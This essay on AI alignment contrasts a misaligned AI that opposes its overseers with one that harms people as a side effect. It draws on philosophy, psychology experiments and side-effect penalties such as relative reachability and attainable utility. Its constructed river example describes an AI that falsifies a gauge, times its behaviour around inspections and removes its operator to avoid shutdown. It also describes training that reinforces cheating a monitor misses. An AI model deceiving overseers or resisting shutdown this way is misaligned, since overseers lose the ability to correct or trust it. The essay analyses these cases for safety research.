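# Opposition and Indifference in Misaligned AI: Harm by Design and Harm as a Side Effect

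## Two ways a misaligned AI can harm people

An artificial intelligence system is misaligned when it pursues a goal that its designers or users did not intend. Such a system could harm people in two ways. It could work against them, for example by deceiving people who could stop it, which is called *opposition*. Or it could harm them as a *side effect* of pursuing an unrelated goal, much as factory owners can ruin a downstream fishery they have never thought about. A monitoring system that would catch a side effect may be useless against opposition, because an AI that opposes its overseers has a reason to fool the monitor.

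### The river

The following example is a constructed one, and later sections come back to it.

An AI runs a data center beside a river and has one job, which is to finish a computation that takes several months. It cools its machines with river water. A town downstream drinks from the same river. A gauge on the bank reports the water level to an operator, who can switch the AI off and will do so if the level falls too far. The AI controls the pumps and can also write to the gauge's output, so it has three options:

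- draw water at the full rate, which is the fastest way to finish if the operator does not step in, and which leaves the town short;
- draw less, finish late, and leave the town enough to drink;
- draw at the full rate and falsify the gauge, so that the operator reads a healthy level while the river drops.

Suppose the AI draws water at the full rate and leaves the gauge alone, and the town's taps run dry. This shortage is a side effect, meaning a result of the AI's action that plays no part in achieving its goal. The AI uses the water to cool the machines that run its computation, and it would pump just as much if nobody lived downstream. Even if the AI can predict the day the taps will fail, the shortage is still a side effect as long as the AI isn't drawing the water in order to cause it.

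Now suppose the AI falsifies the gauge reading. This helps the computation only because the operator sees a normal level and leaves the switch alone. Without her or her switch, the AI would have no reason to touch the gauge. This is opposition, meaning behavior that a system chooses because it defeats what people are trying to do, and that it adjusts when they respond. For example, if the operator grew suspicious and sent a colleague every Monday morning to read a painted measuring staff at the bank, an AI that opposed her would ease off the pumps on Sunday nights so that the water could recover before the reading.

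The opposition here is to the operator and not to the town. The AI gains nothing from the town's thirst, even while it deceives the one person who would relieve it, so a single plan can contain opposition to one person and a side effect on several thousand others. The goal is also the same in every version of the story. An AI that falsifies the gauge has not acquired a grudge along the way; it is still finishing its computation. (Whether falsifying the gauge pays depends on numbers, which come with the discussion of shutdown.)

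### Goals without feelings

The argument does not require an AI to have a mind with desires, though words like "goal" and "reason" suggest one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, are the best-known proponents of the view that an indifferent AI could kill everyone. They make their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online notes. In the notes' *Resources for Chapter 3*, they say an AI "wants" an outcome when it reliably steers the world toward it, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it has human-style feelings. In a separate reply about the values of non-human entities, they add that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not necessarily be conscious. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook,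 similarly writes in a passage quoted by the Future of Life Institute that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions in the service of a badly specified objective.

Very crude systems can cause harm as a side effect, but opposition, at least as a deliberate plan, requires a system that can predict people. In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares start with the thermostat, which holds a temperature steady under a fair range of conditions and so does something a little like wanting. It does not predict consequences, search for actions that lead to a preferred result, or learn from how things turn out. In the river example, a thermostat wired to the pumps could drain the river as thoroughly as the AI does, but it could not plan to mislead the operator, because that requires some model of what she will do when she reads the gauge.

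A trained habit is harder to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that squirrels hoard nuts without knowing that hoarding provides for the winter, because natural selection favored the squirrels that hoarded. An AI could in principle learn to falsify a gauge in the same way, if its training happened to reward the runs in which the gauge read high. The behavior would then exist because it defeated the operator, even though nothing in the system worked that out at the time. Any definition that depends on why a system does something will have to address this case.

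A *final goal* (Yudkowsky and Soares call it "terminal") is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues as a means. In the example, the final goal is the finished computation, while cold water and staying switched on are instrumental goals. Instrumental goals are easier to guess from outside. In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to fuel stops, because drivers have different destinations but almost all of them need to refuel. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. On this view, an AI can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any survival instinct, since it will probably not achieve its final goal if it is switched off.

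The AI at the river is misaligned because its owners wanted it to finish the computation and keep the town supplied, but it pursues only the first goal. This can happen even if nobody asked for anything foolish or cruel. Yudkowsky and Soares trace such gaps to training, which repeatedly strengthens whatever scored well in modern AI systems, even though the scores often can't distinguish the intended goal from a similar one. For example, doing what is good for users and doing what makes them press thumbs-up both fit the same training data, and they argue that current systems have learned something closer to the second. The river AI could have gone wrong in the same way. If it trained only in wet years, "finish the job" and "finish the job without leaving the town short" would have produced identical behavior, so training would not have favored the goal its owners intended.

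A system can also do damage by mistake. If the AI meant to leave the town enough water but misjudged the flow, it would be incompetent rather than misaligned. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses the term *malign failure* for cases where a system stays competent but serves an unintended goal.

### Two kinds of indifference

Writers on AI risk use "indifference" in two senses. *Indifference to people*, which they fear, means giving human welfare no weight, for or against. The AI at the river is indifferent in this sense. An AI that hated the town would count the town's thirst in favor of a plan, but this one does not count it for or against. *Indifference to shutdown* means having no preference about being switched off. Some of these writers want to build AI with this property, because a system with it gains nothing by interfering with the switch.

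An AI can do either kind of harm without the other. If the river AI were indifferent to shutdown but otherwise unchanged, it would have no reason to falsify the gauge, since a false reading could only help it keep running. The operator's control would work as she expects. But the AI would still draw water at the full rate, and the town would still run short until she noticed. Removing the AI's motive to oppose her would not prevent this side effect, but it would leave her able to stop it.

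The reverse combination is less comfortable. Imagine an AI that gives real weight to human welfare and is computing something it expects to save many lives, a vaccine design for instance. It regrets the town's shortage, judges that the vaccine matters more, and falsifies the gauge so that the operator will not interrupt. This AI is not indifferent to people at all, and it is opposing one. So concern for people does not by itself rule out opposition. (An AI indifferent in both senses would be dangerous to the town and harmless to the operator's switch, which is roughly the situation with most industrial machinery.)

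### From 2008 to 2025

The best-known statement of an AI's indifference to people comes from Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). "The AI neither hates you, nor loves you," he wrote, adding that you are made of atoms the AI can use for something else. A draft of the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, is dated 31 August 2006. A slightly different wording is now more popular. For instance, Soares quotes the sentence in *But why would the AI kill us?* as "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you".

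The argument behind the line comes just before it. Yudkowsky supposes an AI that has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that can build things atom by atom, and can therefore rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. He writes that this is fatal unless the AI specifically bases its choices on how the rearrangement affects things like biology and people. A goal that leaves people out is enough to cause their deaths if the AI is powerful enough for its plans to affect them.

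Yudkowsky spends much of the chapter warning against picturing AI as a person. He cites natural selection, which has produced intricate machinery without a mind, as proof that powerful optimization does not need human motives. He also cites an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, whose subjects said that God could attend to many events at once but retold stories as though he handled one at a time. A separate group heard the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimeter of the earth, and made the same mistake, though less strongly. Yudkowsky concludes that people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human still imagine it as one. The experiment tested how people understand and retell stories, and Yudkowsky himself extends the result to judgments about AI risk. Still, the result suggests why a listener might hear "the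 AI will harm us" as "the AI is angry with us".

The 2008 scenario involves very little opposition. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one, so a subjective year of thought takes 31 seconds. He says that with nanotechnology it would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. Nobody in the scenario is in a position like that of the operator at the river. An AI that people can still switch off is in a different situation, and that situation is the relevant one for any system that exists now or will exist soon.

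Later versions rely more on instrumental goals. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) says that there is no reason to expect artificial agents to share human motives such as lust for power, but that more resources help with nearly all goals. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published his answers to a list of claims that Yudkowsky had challenged him to deny. One of them, as Caplan reproduces it, restates the atoms remark by saying that an AI that makes paperclips does not hate you, but that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. This is a stronger claim than the 2008 one, because it says that sparing people would set back the AI's plans. Caplan granted that AIs are "not automatically nice" but found the rest of the list's first item, on how intelligence relates to goals, too full of jargon to judge.

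By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares still described misaligned AI as indifferent, but they also described a good deal of opposition. "The issue is not malice, but indifference," they write in their notes on instrumental convergence, and in their notes on proxies they call human extinction a side effect, a phrase Soares also used on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Yet the notes on instrumental convergence also list what such an AI would do to secure its position: hide any sign that might lead people to shut it down, place copies of itself where nobody will look, and remove people's ability to interfere. By the definitions above, all of these actions are opposition, like falsifying the gauge but on a larger scale.

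Summaries of the book differ over whether the AI opposes people or harms them as a side effect. The publisher's description says AIs will develop goals that put them "in conflict with us", while a review in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, describes the premise as an AI that wants something which destroys us as a side effect. According to Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*, Yudkowsky said on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that something very powerful and indifferent to you tends to wipe you out "on purpose or as a side effect". The purpose he had in mind was preventing people from building rival systems.

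Not everyone accepts the story in either form. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) single out Yudkowsky and Soares's book for criticism, objecting that such stories can't be falsified. This objection has some force against predictions about superintelligence, which nobody can yet test, but less against the distinction between opposition and indifference. That distinction applies to any system that can affect people and predict how they will respond, including systems that researchers can study in a laboratory today.

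The rest of the subject depends on two open questions. The first is how to tell opposition from harm as a side effect. An operator who finds a dry riverbed while the gauge reads "normal" knows that something is wrong, but she can't tell from this alone whether silt has blocked the sensor or the AI is deceiving her. The second is whether harm as a side effect stays separate from opposition once people react to it. The river AI was not opposed to anyone at first, but when the town complained and the operator moved to shut it off, it had a reason to deceive her.

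## Side effect, means, obstacle and hostility

Some harms fit neither "opposition" nor "side effect" very well. Suppose silt clogs the intake pipe at the river data center, and the AI has no tool to clear it. It sends a work order to a maintenance diver and leaves the pumps running while he works, since stopping them would cause a day's delay. The diver clears the pipe, and the suction injures him. The AI wasn't working against him, because it needed him to succeed. But his injury also differs from the townspeople's water shortage, because it came from a job the AI gave him. The townspeople would go short of water even if the AI never dealt with them.

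It helps to ask what part the injured person plays in the plan. There are four possible answers:

- *Side effect*: neither the harm nor anything the AI does to the person helps it reach its goal. The town's water shortage is an example.
- *Means*: the AI involves people, or their bodies, in its plan because their involvement helps, and the involvement harms them. The diver is one case. Another would be an AI that moved its hardware into a hospital basement so that nobody would dare to cut the power.
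- *Obstacle*: someone's presence or activity stands in the way, and the AI harms them in getting rid of it. The river AI might send the operator's employer forged evidence of sabotage, so that he fires her and nobody watches the gauge.
- *Hostility*: the harm is itself what the AI is pursuing. If a programmer reversed a sign in the AI's objective, so that it scored higher the less water reached the town, it would keep pumping even with no machines to cool.

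We can tell these relations apart by imagining two changes to the story. In the first, the person was never there. In the second, the person is there but escapes harm by luck, and everything else goes as the AI planned.

| Relation | If the person had never been there | If the person came through unharmed |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | The AI does equally well | The AI does equally well |
| Means | The AI loses something useful | The AI does equally well |
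| Obstacle | The AI does better | The AI does equally well, provided the person is out of the way |
| Hostility | The AI has nobody to harm | The AI has failed |

Only a hostile AI needs the harm. An AI that uses people or clears them out of its way can still be indifferent to them. (Hateful text from a language model does not establish hostility in this sense, a point that matters for some of the experiments.)

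Whether an AI is using people or removing them affects what it is likely to do next. If it depends on divers to clear pipes, it has a reason to keep some of them alive and working, at least until it finds an easier way. When the operator is in its way, it has a reason to act before she reaches the switch.

Opposition can arise in any of these relations once people resist. If the diver refuses to go down and the AI threatens him, it is opposing someone it wants to use. But the AI can also face a human obstacle without opposing anyone. If a camper is asleep where its excavator is about to cut a new channel, the AI would deal with him as it would a boulder, because what he is trying to do plays no part in its plan.

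### Double effect

Philosophers have long argued about the line between means and side effects, mostly in connection with the *doctrine of double effect*. According to this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing something good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. Thomas Aquinas usually gets the credit for it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains. He argued that someone may kill an attacker in self-defense if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Joseph Mangan's version of 1949 has four conditions:

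- the act is good in itself, or at least neutral;
- the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the good effect does not come about by means of the bad one;
- there is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The usual illustration involves two bomber pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. The two may expect the same number of deaths. But if every civilian happened to be out of town that night, only the tactical bomber could succeed.

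The doctrine does not excuse the river AI, because a harm can be a side effect and still be indefensible. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a doctor can't justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying she only meant to relieve the pain. Michael Walzer adds that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some risk or burden themselves to keep it small. An AI that is indifferent to people could meet these requirements only by luck, because it never weighs the harm.

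Some philosophers deny that the difference between intending and foreseeing ever matters morally, but they can still use it to predict behavior. For example, they can predict the terror bomber's return trip from his plan without judging his character.

### Use and removal

Mangan's conditions have no separate category for obstacles. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, accounted for them by asking whether the agent intends to involve the victim, rather than whether the agent intends the harm. In *direct agency*, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and that involvement at least partly causes their harm. In *indirect agency*, the agent has no such plan for them, or the plan is not what harms them. Quinn thinks direct agency needs a stronger justification because it carries an offensive presumption that the victim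 is available for the agent's purposes.

Direct agency is either *opportunistic*, when the agent profits from the victim's presence, as the terror bomber does, or *eliminative*, when the agent removes a difficulty that the victim presents. These correspond to "means" and "obstacle" in the list above. Hostility gets less attention in this literature because hardly anyone defends it. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, takes it as fairly uncontroversial that causing harm as an end in itself is wrong, except perhaps when people deserve it.

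Philosophers disagree about when harming someone counts as removing an obstacle and when it counts as using them. Suppose you are running from a maniac and a bystander blocks the only bridge. Pushing him off seems like removing an obstacle, yet it also seems plainly wrong. Jonathan Quong, who thinks killing an innocent threat can be permissible because it is eliminative, argues that the bridge case is opportunistic because the bystander has a claim to the space he occupies and the runner takes it from him. More generally, Quong holds that we use someone as a mere means to survival if we kill them when we could not survive without them or something that is rightfully theirs. Ross (2015), in *On Killing Threats as a Means*, describes this exchange and doubts that people's rights over themselves extend to property in this way.

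Quong's rule would change how we classify the river case. If the water belongs to the town, an AI that drains the river to stay in operation is using the townspeople, and their thirst is not merely a side effect. That may be the right way to assign blame, but it is less helpful for predicting an AI's behavior, because the classification depends on who owns the river, and the AI would pump the same way whoever owned it. For prediction, the shortage is better treated as a side effect.

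Ross also notes that removing people need not involve killing them. Tony Soprano, the television gangster, could get rid of his neighbors by intimidating them or buying their houses. An AI could likewise remove the operator by arranging her promotion, which would harm nobody directly but would leave no one watching the river.

### The atoms and the closeness problem

Yudkowsky's best-known remark about AI is that it can use your atoms for something else, and he and Soares describe human extinction as a side effect. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. An AI that takes a woman's body apart for its carbon needs the carbon, not her death. If she somehow went on living without the carbon, the plan would work just as well. On a strict reading, her death is a side effect because it plays no part in achieving the goal, but most people would call that absurd.

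The *closeness problem* is that some harms lie so close to what an agent intends that denying he intends them seems like a trick, yet it is hard to say how close is too close. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes Philippa Foot's classic example at length. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, floodwater is rising, and the explorers trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. Foot imagines them pleading that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Jonathan Bennett raised the same problem with the terror bomber, who only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over. Her strategy would still have worked if they came back to life afterward. As McMahan observes, hardly any killer strictly needs a death, so on this narrow reading of intention the doctrine would condemn almost nothing.

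One response, proposed in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, is to explain closeness through the difference between causing something and constituting it. Applied to the cave, this suggests that the man's being in small pieces constitutes his death, rather than causing it as a later event. Taking a body apart atom by atom also constitutes a death, whereas draining a river only causes deaths.

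McMahan doubts that closeness can separate intended harm from side effects. He imagines a person whose only defense against a lethal attack is to fire a flamethrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas say that she need only intend to stop her attacker, although she foresees that the flames will kill him. But killing him is about as close to stopping him as killing the civilians is to making them look dead in the bomber's case. A rule that counts the bomber's killings as intended may therefore count hers as intended too, even though Aquinas set out to defend killing in self-defense.

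Quinn's approach avoids the issue by not requiring that the agent intend any harm. The terror bomber certainly intends her bombs to hit civilians, and that is enough. Fischer and colleagues reply with an example. Jack is in a library and wants to ask Mary on a date, but Sam is sitting nearby. To get rid of Sam, Jack makes up a story about music at a coffeehouse. Sam drives there, and a drunk driver kills him on the way. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes, and Sam died as a result, so Quinn's definition puts Jack in the same category as the terror bomber.

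Quinn could tighten the definition by requiring that the harm come from exactly the aspect of the plan that served the agent. Jack needed Sam out of the library, not on the road, so he would no longer qualify. But the terror bomber would no longer qualify either, because she needed the civilians only to look dead, so the question of closeness returns.

McMahan's repair adds the agent's beliefs. On his definition, direct agency requires that the agent strictly intend some effect on a person, and that one of the following hold:

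- the effect is itself bad for that person;
- the agent believes that it is bad for them under another description;
- the agent believes that it is enough, in the circumstances, to cause them significant harm or a high probability of such harm.

Jack had no such belief about a trip to a coffeehouse, whereas the bomber knows what effects bombs have. McMahan's definition, unlike Quinn's, also covers failed attempts.

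Other philosophers think the problem needs less theory. Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, argues that the test should be our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given thing, rather than a theory of closeness. By that standard, nobody would accept "I only took her carbon." Stuchlik, in *The Closeness Problem*, holds that philosophers have exaggerated the difficulty and that the doctrine needs no criterion of closeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution has emerged.

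Formal definitions of intention run into the same difficulty. McMahan's version is the most useful for AI because it depends only on what the AI intends to do to a person and what it expects to follow. An AI that takes people apart for materials, knowing what this does to them, uses them as a means. An AI that takes the river or the air, and leaves people to die without it, harms them as a side effect, because it intends no effect on them. So the remark about atoms, taken literally, describes using people as a means, while "side effect" is accurate for the parts of the story in which people die from changes to their surroundings.

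### Purpose and knowledge in law

Criminal law grades harm on a different scale, which measures what the agent was aiming at and what he knew. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, has four grades:

- A person causes a result *purposely* if it is his conscious object to cause it.
- He causes it *knowingly* if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it.
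- He acts *recklessly* if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- He acts *negligently* if he should be aware of such a risk and is not.

In the last two grades, the lapse must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

LawShelf, a legal education site, illustrates the top two grades with a bomb on an airliner. Wilma wants Fred and Betty dead, and her bomb kills all one hundred people on board. She kills Fred and Betty purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly.

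In the river case, the Code's grades mostly distinguish among side effects. An AI that can predict the day the taps will fail causes the shortage knowingly. One that sees a one-in-three chance of a shortage and pumps anyway would be reckless. Negligence is harder to apply because it needs a standard for what the agent should have noticed. Courts use the standard of a reasonable person, which suits the owners of a data center better than their software.

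The grades also apply separately to each result of an act. The AI has the diver in the pipe on purpose, but injures him knowingly or recklessly. So "purposely" does not cover every harm to people whom an AI uses or removes. Under the Code, a conditional purpose still counts, unless the condition negates the harm that the law is meant to prevent. This matters because an AI that plans to lock the operator out only if she reaches for the switch may behave perfectly for years while holding that plan.

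### The chairman

Ordinary speakers don't distinguish purpose from knowledge as neatly as the Code does. For *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead, and the environment is harmed. The other story is the same, except that the program helps the environment and the chairman doesn't care about helping it.

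In the harm story, 82% of readers said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. In the help story, 77% said he had *not* helped it intentionally. His attitude and the environment's role in his plan are the same in both stories.

A second experiment, with 42 people, replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill and doesn't care what happens to the men. When the order moved them into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of danger, 70% said he had not done so intentionally. Across both experiments, participants' ratings averaged 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and people who assigned more praise or blame were more likely to call the effect intentional. Knobe suggests that the difference between blame and praise may explain the difference in judgments of intention, though the correlation doesn't show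 which judgment comes first.

The result has mostly replicated. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated 28 published findings, including this one, using protocols that had been peer-reviewed in advance. *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in FORRT's replication atlas, reports an effect of 1.75 standard deviations in that study, compared with 1.45 in the original, and lists a second successful replication by Cova and colleagues. One replication failed. Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, wrote sixteen stories, gave each to 26 Iranian university students, and found the asymmetry in none of them. The country, the stories or the small groups could explain this failure, and it does not outweigh the larger study.

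The chairman closely resembles an AI that is indifferent to people, because he pursues one goal, knows about the damage, and gives it no weight. If readers judge machines as they judge chairmen, which these experiments did not test, they will tend to call an AI's harmful side effects intentional because the effects are bad. This may not be a mistake, since calling an act intentional may partly be a way of assigning blame. But when a user or a newspaper says an AI caused harm intentionally, this is weak evidence that the harm served the AI's goal.

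### Modeling people and opposing them

A system can model people without opposing them, though accurate predictions can make it look as if it is plotting against them. Something that has no model of people can still defeat everything they try.

Suppose the river AI did care whether the town has water. It learns when people shower, when the school fills its pool and which football matches are followed by many people using the bathroom at once, and it slows the pumps shortly before each peak. The deceptive AI, which slows the pumps on Sunday nights so that the river looks healthy for Monday's reading, relies on the same kind of prediction, and a log of pump speeds would show similar dips in both cases. The two AIs behave differently when people change their habits. If the Monday readings stop, the deceptive AI no longer has a reason to slow the pumps on Sundays, even if the town needs the water,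 while the considerate AI goes on slowing them for as long as the town needs it. Since both AIs adjust to what people do, an adjustment counts as opposition only if it defeats what people are trying to do.

Resistant bacteria are the reverse case. When a patient takes an antibiotic, a few bacteria may have a protective mutation, and these survive and multiply. If doctors switch to another drug, the same can happen again. The infection keeps surviving treatment, although no bacterium has any representation of a doctor or a drug.

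Training could have a similar effect on an AI. Suppose developers penalize any run in which a monitor detects cheating. Runs that cheat in ways the monitor misses still score well, so training strengthens whatever produced them. If the developers improve the monitor and train again, training may reinforce cheating that the new version misses. None of this requires the AI to know that a monitor exists.

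There is a good case that opposition requires a model of the opponent. It is hard to see how a system could choose to defeat people's aims without representing those aims. Without this requirement, water that seeps around a dam might count as opposing the engineers. A model also makes a practical difference, because selection can only find a way past existing defenses, whereas a system that understands the operator can prepare for a measure she has not thought of yet.

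The case for saying no starts from the defender's position. It doesn't help a doctor who has run out of antibiotics that the bacteria bear her no ill will and know nothing about her. Resistance also spreads because it defeats the drug, in the sense that this correctly explains why the resistant strain is there. Seeping water is different, because no process preserved its path for getting past the engineers.

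The disagreement gets smaller if one asks what does the adjusting. When a drug changes, each bacterium lives or dies as it is, and the population adjusts over generations. Similarly, suppose an AI learned in training to falsify the gauge, but has no model of the operator and is no longer learning. When she sends a colleague to read the painted staff, the AI will keep falsifying the gauge, and she will catch it. Its behavior once defeated people, but it can't adjust when they change what they do. If its developers then retrain it on the runs that still look healthy, the training process makes the adjustment that the AI couldn't.

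So opposition is possible without a model of the opponent, but it belongs to the whole selection process and not to the individual system. An operator who finds that an AI has no representation of her can rule out a plan to deceive her. She would still have to check whether training had rewarded behavior that she failed to catch.

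## How side effects are measured and penalized

The river AI drains the town's water because nothing in its goal depends on the town. Its designers could add the town's supply to the goal, but they would also have to add the fish, the farms and the bridge's footings, and they would still forget something. Researchers have therefore looked for a single penalty that would make an AI careful about everything its designers failed to list. Several such penalties work in small test worlds, but the most obvious one also gives an AI a reason to stop people from making their own changes.

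*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem for reinforcement learning, in which a system (the *agent*) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In their example, a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path, so the robot will probably knock it over. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract reward for breaking it, but nobody can do this for every wall, socket and ornament. They argue that an objective that covers one part of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest. If the reward is the same whether the vase is whole or broken, the robot will break it to save even one second.

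They also expect side effects to be bad on average, because the current state of the world may already reflect what people want. This gives designers some reason to discourage change in general, even when they can't say which changes would be harmful.

In this literature, a "side effect" is roughly any disruption that the designer would not have wanted. The term applies whether or not the disruption helped the agent, so it can also cover harms that count as means or obstacles in the earlier classification.

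### Reward minus change

Amodei and colleagues suggested an *impact regularizer*, which is a penalty for changing the environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the agent acts, and $s'_{t+1}$ is a *baseline* state to compare it with. The function $d$ measures how far apart the two states are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that difference. With a suitable $\beta$, the agent walks around a vase because the detour takes little extra effort, but it still breaks eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

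The designer has to choose a baseline. There are three main candidates:

- the *starting state*, which is the world as the agent found it;
- *inaction*, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start;
- *stepwise inaction*, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

The designer also has to choose $d$. One option is to measure how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. But this penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* avoids this by measuring how much harder each state is to reach than it would be from the baseline, and averaging over every state, including those that are no harder to reach:

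$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all possible states, and $R(x; y)$ is the reachability of $y$ from $x$. In the simplest version, reachability is 1 if the agent can get from $x$ to $y$ at all and 0 if it can't. A discounted version assigns lower values to states that take longer to reach.

For example, suppose an agent is on square 1 of a four-square corridor, with a box on square 2. The agent can push the box but can't pull it or get past it. From the start, the agent can reach all six possible arrangements of agent and box. After one push it can reach five, so the penalty is 1/6. After a second push the box is against the end wall and the agent can reach only three, so the penalty is 3/6. A penalty based only on getting back to the start would be 1 in both cases, and the agent would have no reason to stop after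 the first push.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure change by its effect on other goals the agent might have had. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary goals and the following reward:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

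$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal $i$ by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursuing that goal as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, so the baseline here is stepwise inaction. The weight $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$.

Suppose the corridor has one auxiliary goal, which gives 1 point for each step that the box is on square 3, and each step's delay cuts a reward by 10%. At the start, the agent could collect 9 points if it pushed at once and 8.1 if it first waited a step, so the push changes the total by 0.9. Once the box is on square 3, leaving it there is worth 10 points and pushing it to the wall is worth 1, a change of 9. Dividing each change by the value of doing nothing gives 0.11 for the first push and 0.9 for the second. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default in Turner's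 experiments, the agent loses 0.07 for the first push and 0.60 for the second. AUP penalizes the first push even though it helped the auxiliary goal, because AUP counts gains as well as losses.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to discourage side effects. They argue that this works because damage that blocks one goal tends to block many others. A broken machine, for instance, can't make any product. But AUP and relative reachability both measure what the agent could still do, so harm to people counts only to the extent that it changes that.

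### How a penalty on change becomes obstruction

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent penalized for any difference from the initial state would resist other sources of change, including the actions of other agents. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind later demonstrated this *interference* in a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares. The agent has to reach a goal square in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves one square along the belt each turn, and a hungry diner eats it if it reaches the end. The agent can take the dish off the belt by stepping onto the dish's square, but it can reach the goal just as quickly without doing so.

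To see what goes wrong, ignore the agent's position and consider only the dish. It is either on the belt, on the counter where the agent has put it, or eaten. Suppose the agent could put it back on the belt later. With a starting-state baseline, relative reachability leads to interference in four steps:

1. At the start, all three states are reachable. Once the diner has eaten, only "eaten" is, so two of the three states are lost.
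2. The penalty is therefore 2/3. The agent pays it even though the diner caused the change, because the formula compares the world with the start and takes no account of who changed it.
3. If the agent moves the dish to the counter, all three states remain reachable and the penalty is zero.
4. The task reward is the same either way, so the agent earns more by taking away the diner's meal.

The other baselines give different results, because the dish is already "eaten" in a world where the agent does nothing:

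| Baseline and measure | Penalty if the diner eats | Penalty if the agent takes the dish |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 2/3 | 0 |
| Inaction, counting only lost options | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction, counting any change | 0 | 2/3 |

In the experiment, Krakovna and colleagues scored behavior from 0, for interfering, to 1, for the best behavior. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it had nothing to gain by touching the dish and mostly left it alone. Agents with a starting-state baseline scored 0 under both relative reachability and attainable utility, so the side-effect penalty made them behave worse than the agent with no penalty.

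The diner was irrelevant to the agent without the penalty, but now he is an obstacle, because the agent does better if he doesn't eat. The gridworld agent doesn't model his hunger, and would treat a dish about to fall off the belt the same way. A more capable agent with the same penalty would have a reason to predict what he will do and put the dish out of his reach. This would be opposition, caused by a rule the designers added to prevent harm.

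The same could happen at the river. Suppose the designers penalize the AI for any lasting difference between the valley today and the valley on the day they installed it. The AI draws less water, as they hoped. But if the town then decides to drain a marsh and build houses on it, the AI has a reason to corrupt the survey data so that the builders give up.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines an *interference incentive*. Suppose the task reward is removed, leaving only the extra reward for avoiding side effects. The agent has an interference incentive if some policy (a rule for choosing actions) then does better than the default policy, such as doing nothing, because the extra reward alone gives it a reason to act.

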